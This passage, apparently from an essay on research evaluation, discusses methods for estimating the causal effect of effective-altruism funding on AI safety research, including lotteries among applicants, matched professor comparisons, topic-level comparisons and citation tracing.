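Some runners-up will also have received EA money elsewhere, perhaps through a mentorship programme or Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The comparison would then show only what the fellowship added to the other EA programmes, which could be very little even if all of them together had a large effect. And if applying changed people's interests, as it may have done in Sweden, the runners-up don't show what would have happened if the fellowship had not existed. Adding similar students who never applied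 would help, though they may have stayed away because they were less interested in safety.

A lottery would avoid the problem of unequal applicants. In a future round, the funder could accept the strongest applicants, reject the weakest and draw lots among those in the middle whom its reviewers couldn't rank with confidence. It would lose little by doing so, but the results would take at least five years, and the funder might need several rounds to get a large enough sample.

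### Matching funded professors with similar ones

For professors, a researcher could match each of the 19 university recipients of the 2022 alignment grants with several unfunded professors who were similar in 2021 in field, seniority, publication rate and, above all, topics. Suppose that safety papers then rose from 5% to 40% of the funded professors' output, and from 5% to 25% of the others'. The 20-point rise that both groups shared, probably because of language models, would have happened without the grants, and the remaining 15 points would be the estimate of the grants' effect.

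All the data except rejected proposals are public, and the researcher could use the Swedish study's method of measuring how closely a person's papers match a call. The main weakness is that publications don't show motive. Two professors can have identical records in 2021 even though one has been reading about misalignment for a year and is looking for a way to work on it. That professor is more likely to apply, and would also have been more likely to move into AI safety without a grant. Checking whether the two groups' publications were already diverging before 2022 would catch some of these cases, but not researchers whose interest had not yet appeared in their papers.

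A better comparison group might be any researchers whose good proposals Open Philanthropy turned down or never got round to because it lacked the staff to assess them. They wanted to do safety research and missed out for a reason unrelated to quality. Myers used NIH's budget constraints in a similar way. Identifying these researchers would require Open Philanthropy to give access to its files, and there may be few of them, given Favaloro's remark about the lack of excellent projects.

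### Comparing neighbouring research topics

Individual careers can't show whether grants made a whole subject grow. One could test this by comparing language-model topics that EA funders supported with similar ones they mostly ignored, since ChatGPT would have affected both about equally. If the funded topics grew no faster, it would be hard to credit the grants with much of their growth.

The conference study provides data on 17 safety topics, but only from three machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten venues published between 2020 and 2025. About 76% are from machine-learning conferences, 21% from language-processing conferences and 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society. The last two groups published much of the unfunded work on fairness, auditing and the behaviour of language models that would make a good comparison. Someone would still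 have to record how much EA money went to each topic in each year.

One difficulty is that researchers move between the topics. If one person leaves fairness for interpretability because of a grant, the funded topic gains a researcher and the comparison topic loses one, so the gap grows by two although the grant drew in only one person. A more serious difficulty is that funders choose topics they expect to become important. Interpretability might have grown faster than similar topics without any grants, for the same reasons that attracted the funders.

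A method used to study pharmaceutical research offers a partial solution. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, uses quirks in NIH's peer review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. The areas that happened to get more money later led to more patents by companies. A study of AI safety would need a similarly arbitrary difference in funding, such as a topic that went without grants for a year because the one person who understood it had left the funder. With a single main funder and a few dozen academic grants, there may be too few such accidents to measure the money's effect.

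### Following citations from funded to unfunded work

The most important delayed effects would be on people who never received EA money, and citations are one way to find those people. Azoulay and colleagues also developed a method for linking particular NIH grants to companies' later inventions. A similar study here would start with safety papers that acknowledge an EA funder, then look for later papers citing them whose authors had never published on safety before and had no EA funding. It would need complete acknowledgements, a citation database and each author's earlier publications.

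The links would be easy to overcount, because authors often cite a well-known paper out of courtesy or because a reviewer asked them to. A better count would include only papers that reuse a funded paper's data, code or method, or that were written to answer a question it raised. A comparison with similar unfunded papers of the same age would show whether newcomers relied on funded work unusually often.

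Even a newcomer who relied heavily on a funded paper might have managed without it. While defending some early safety papers, Jacob Steinhardt accepted that similar ones would probably have appeared within three years. On that estimate, a student who took up safety in 2025 because of a funded paper from 2019 could have found a close substitute published by 2022 without EA funding.
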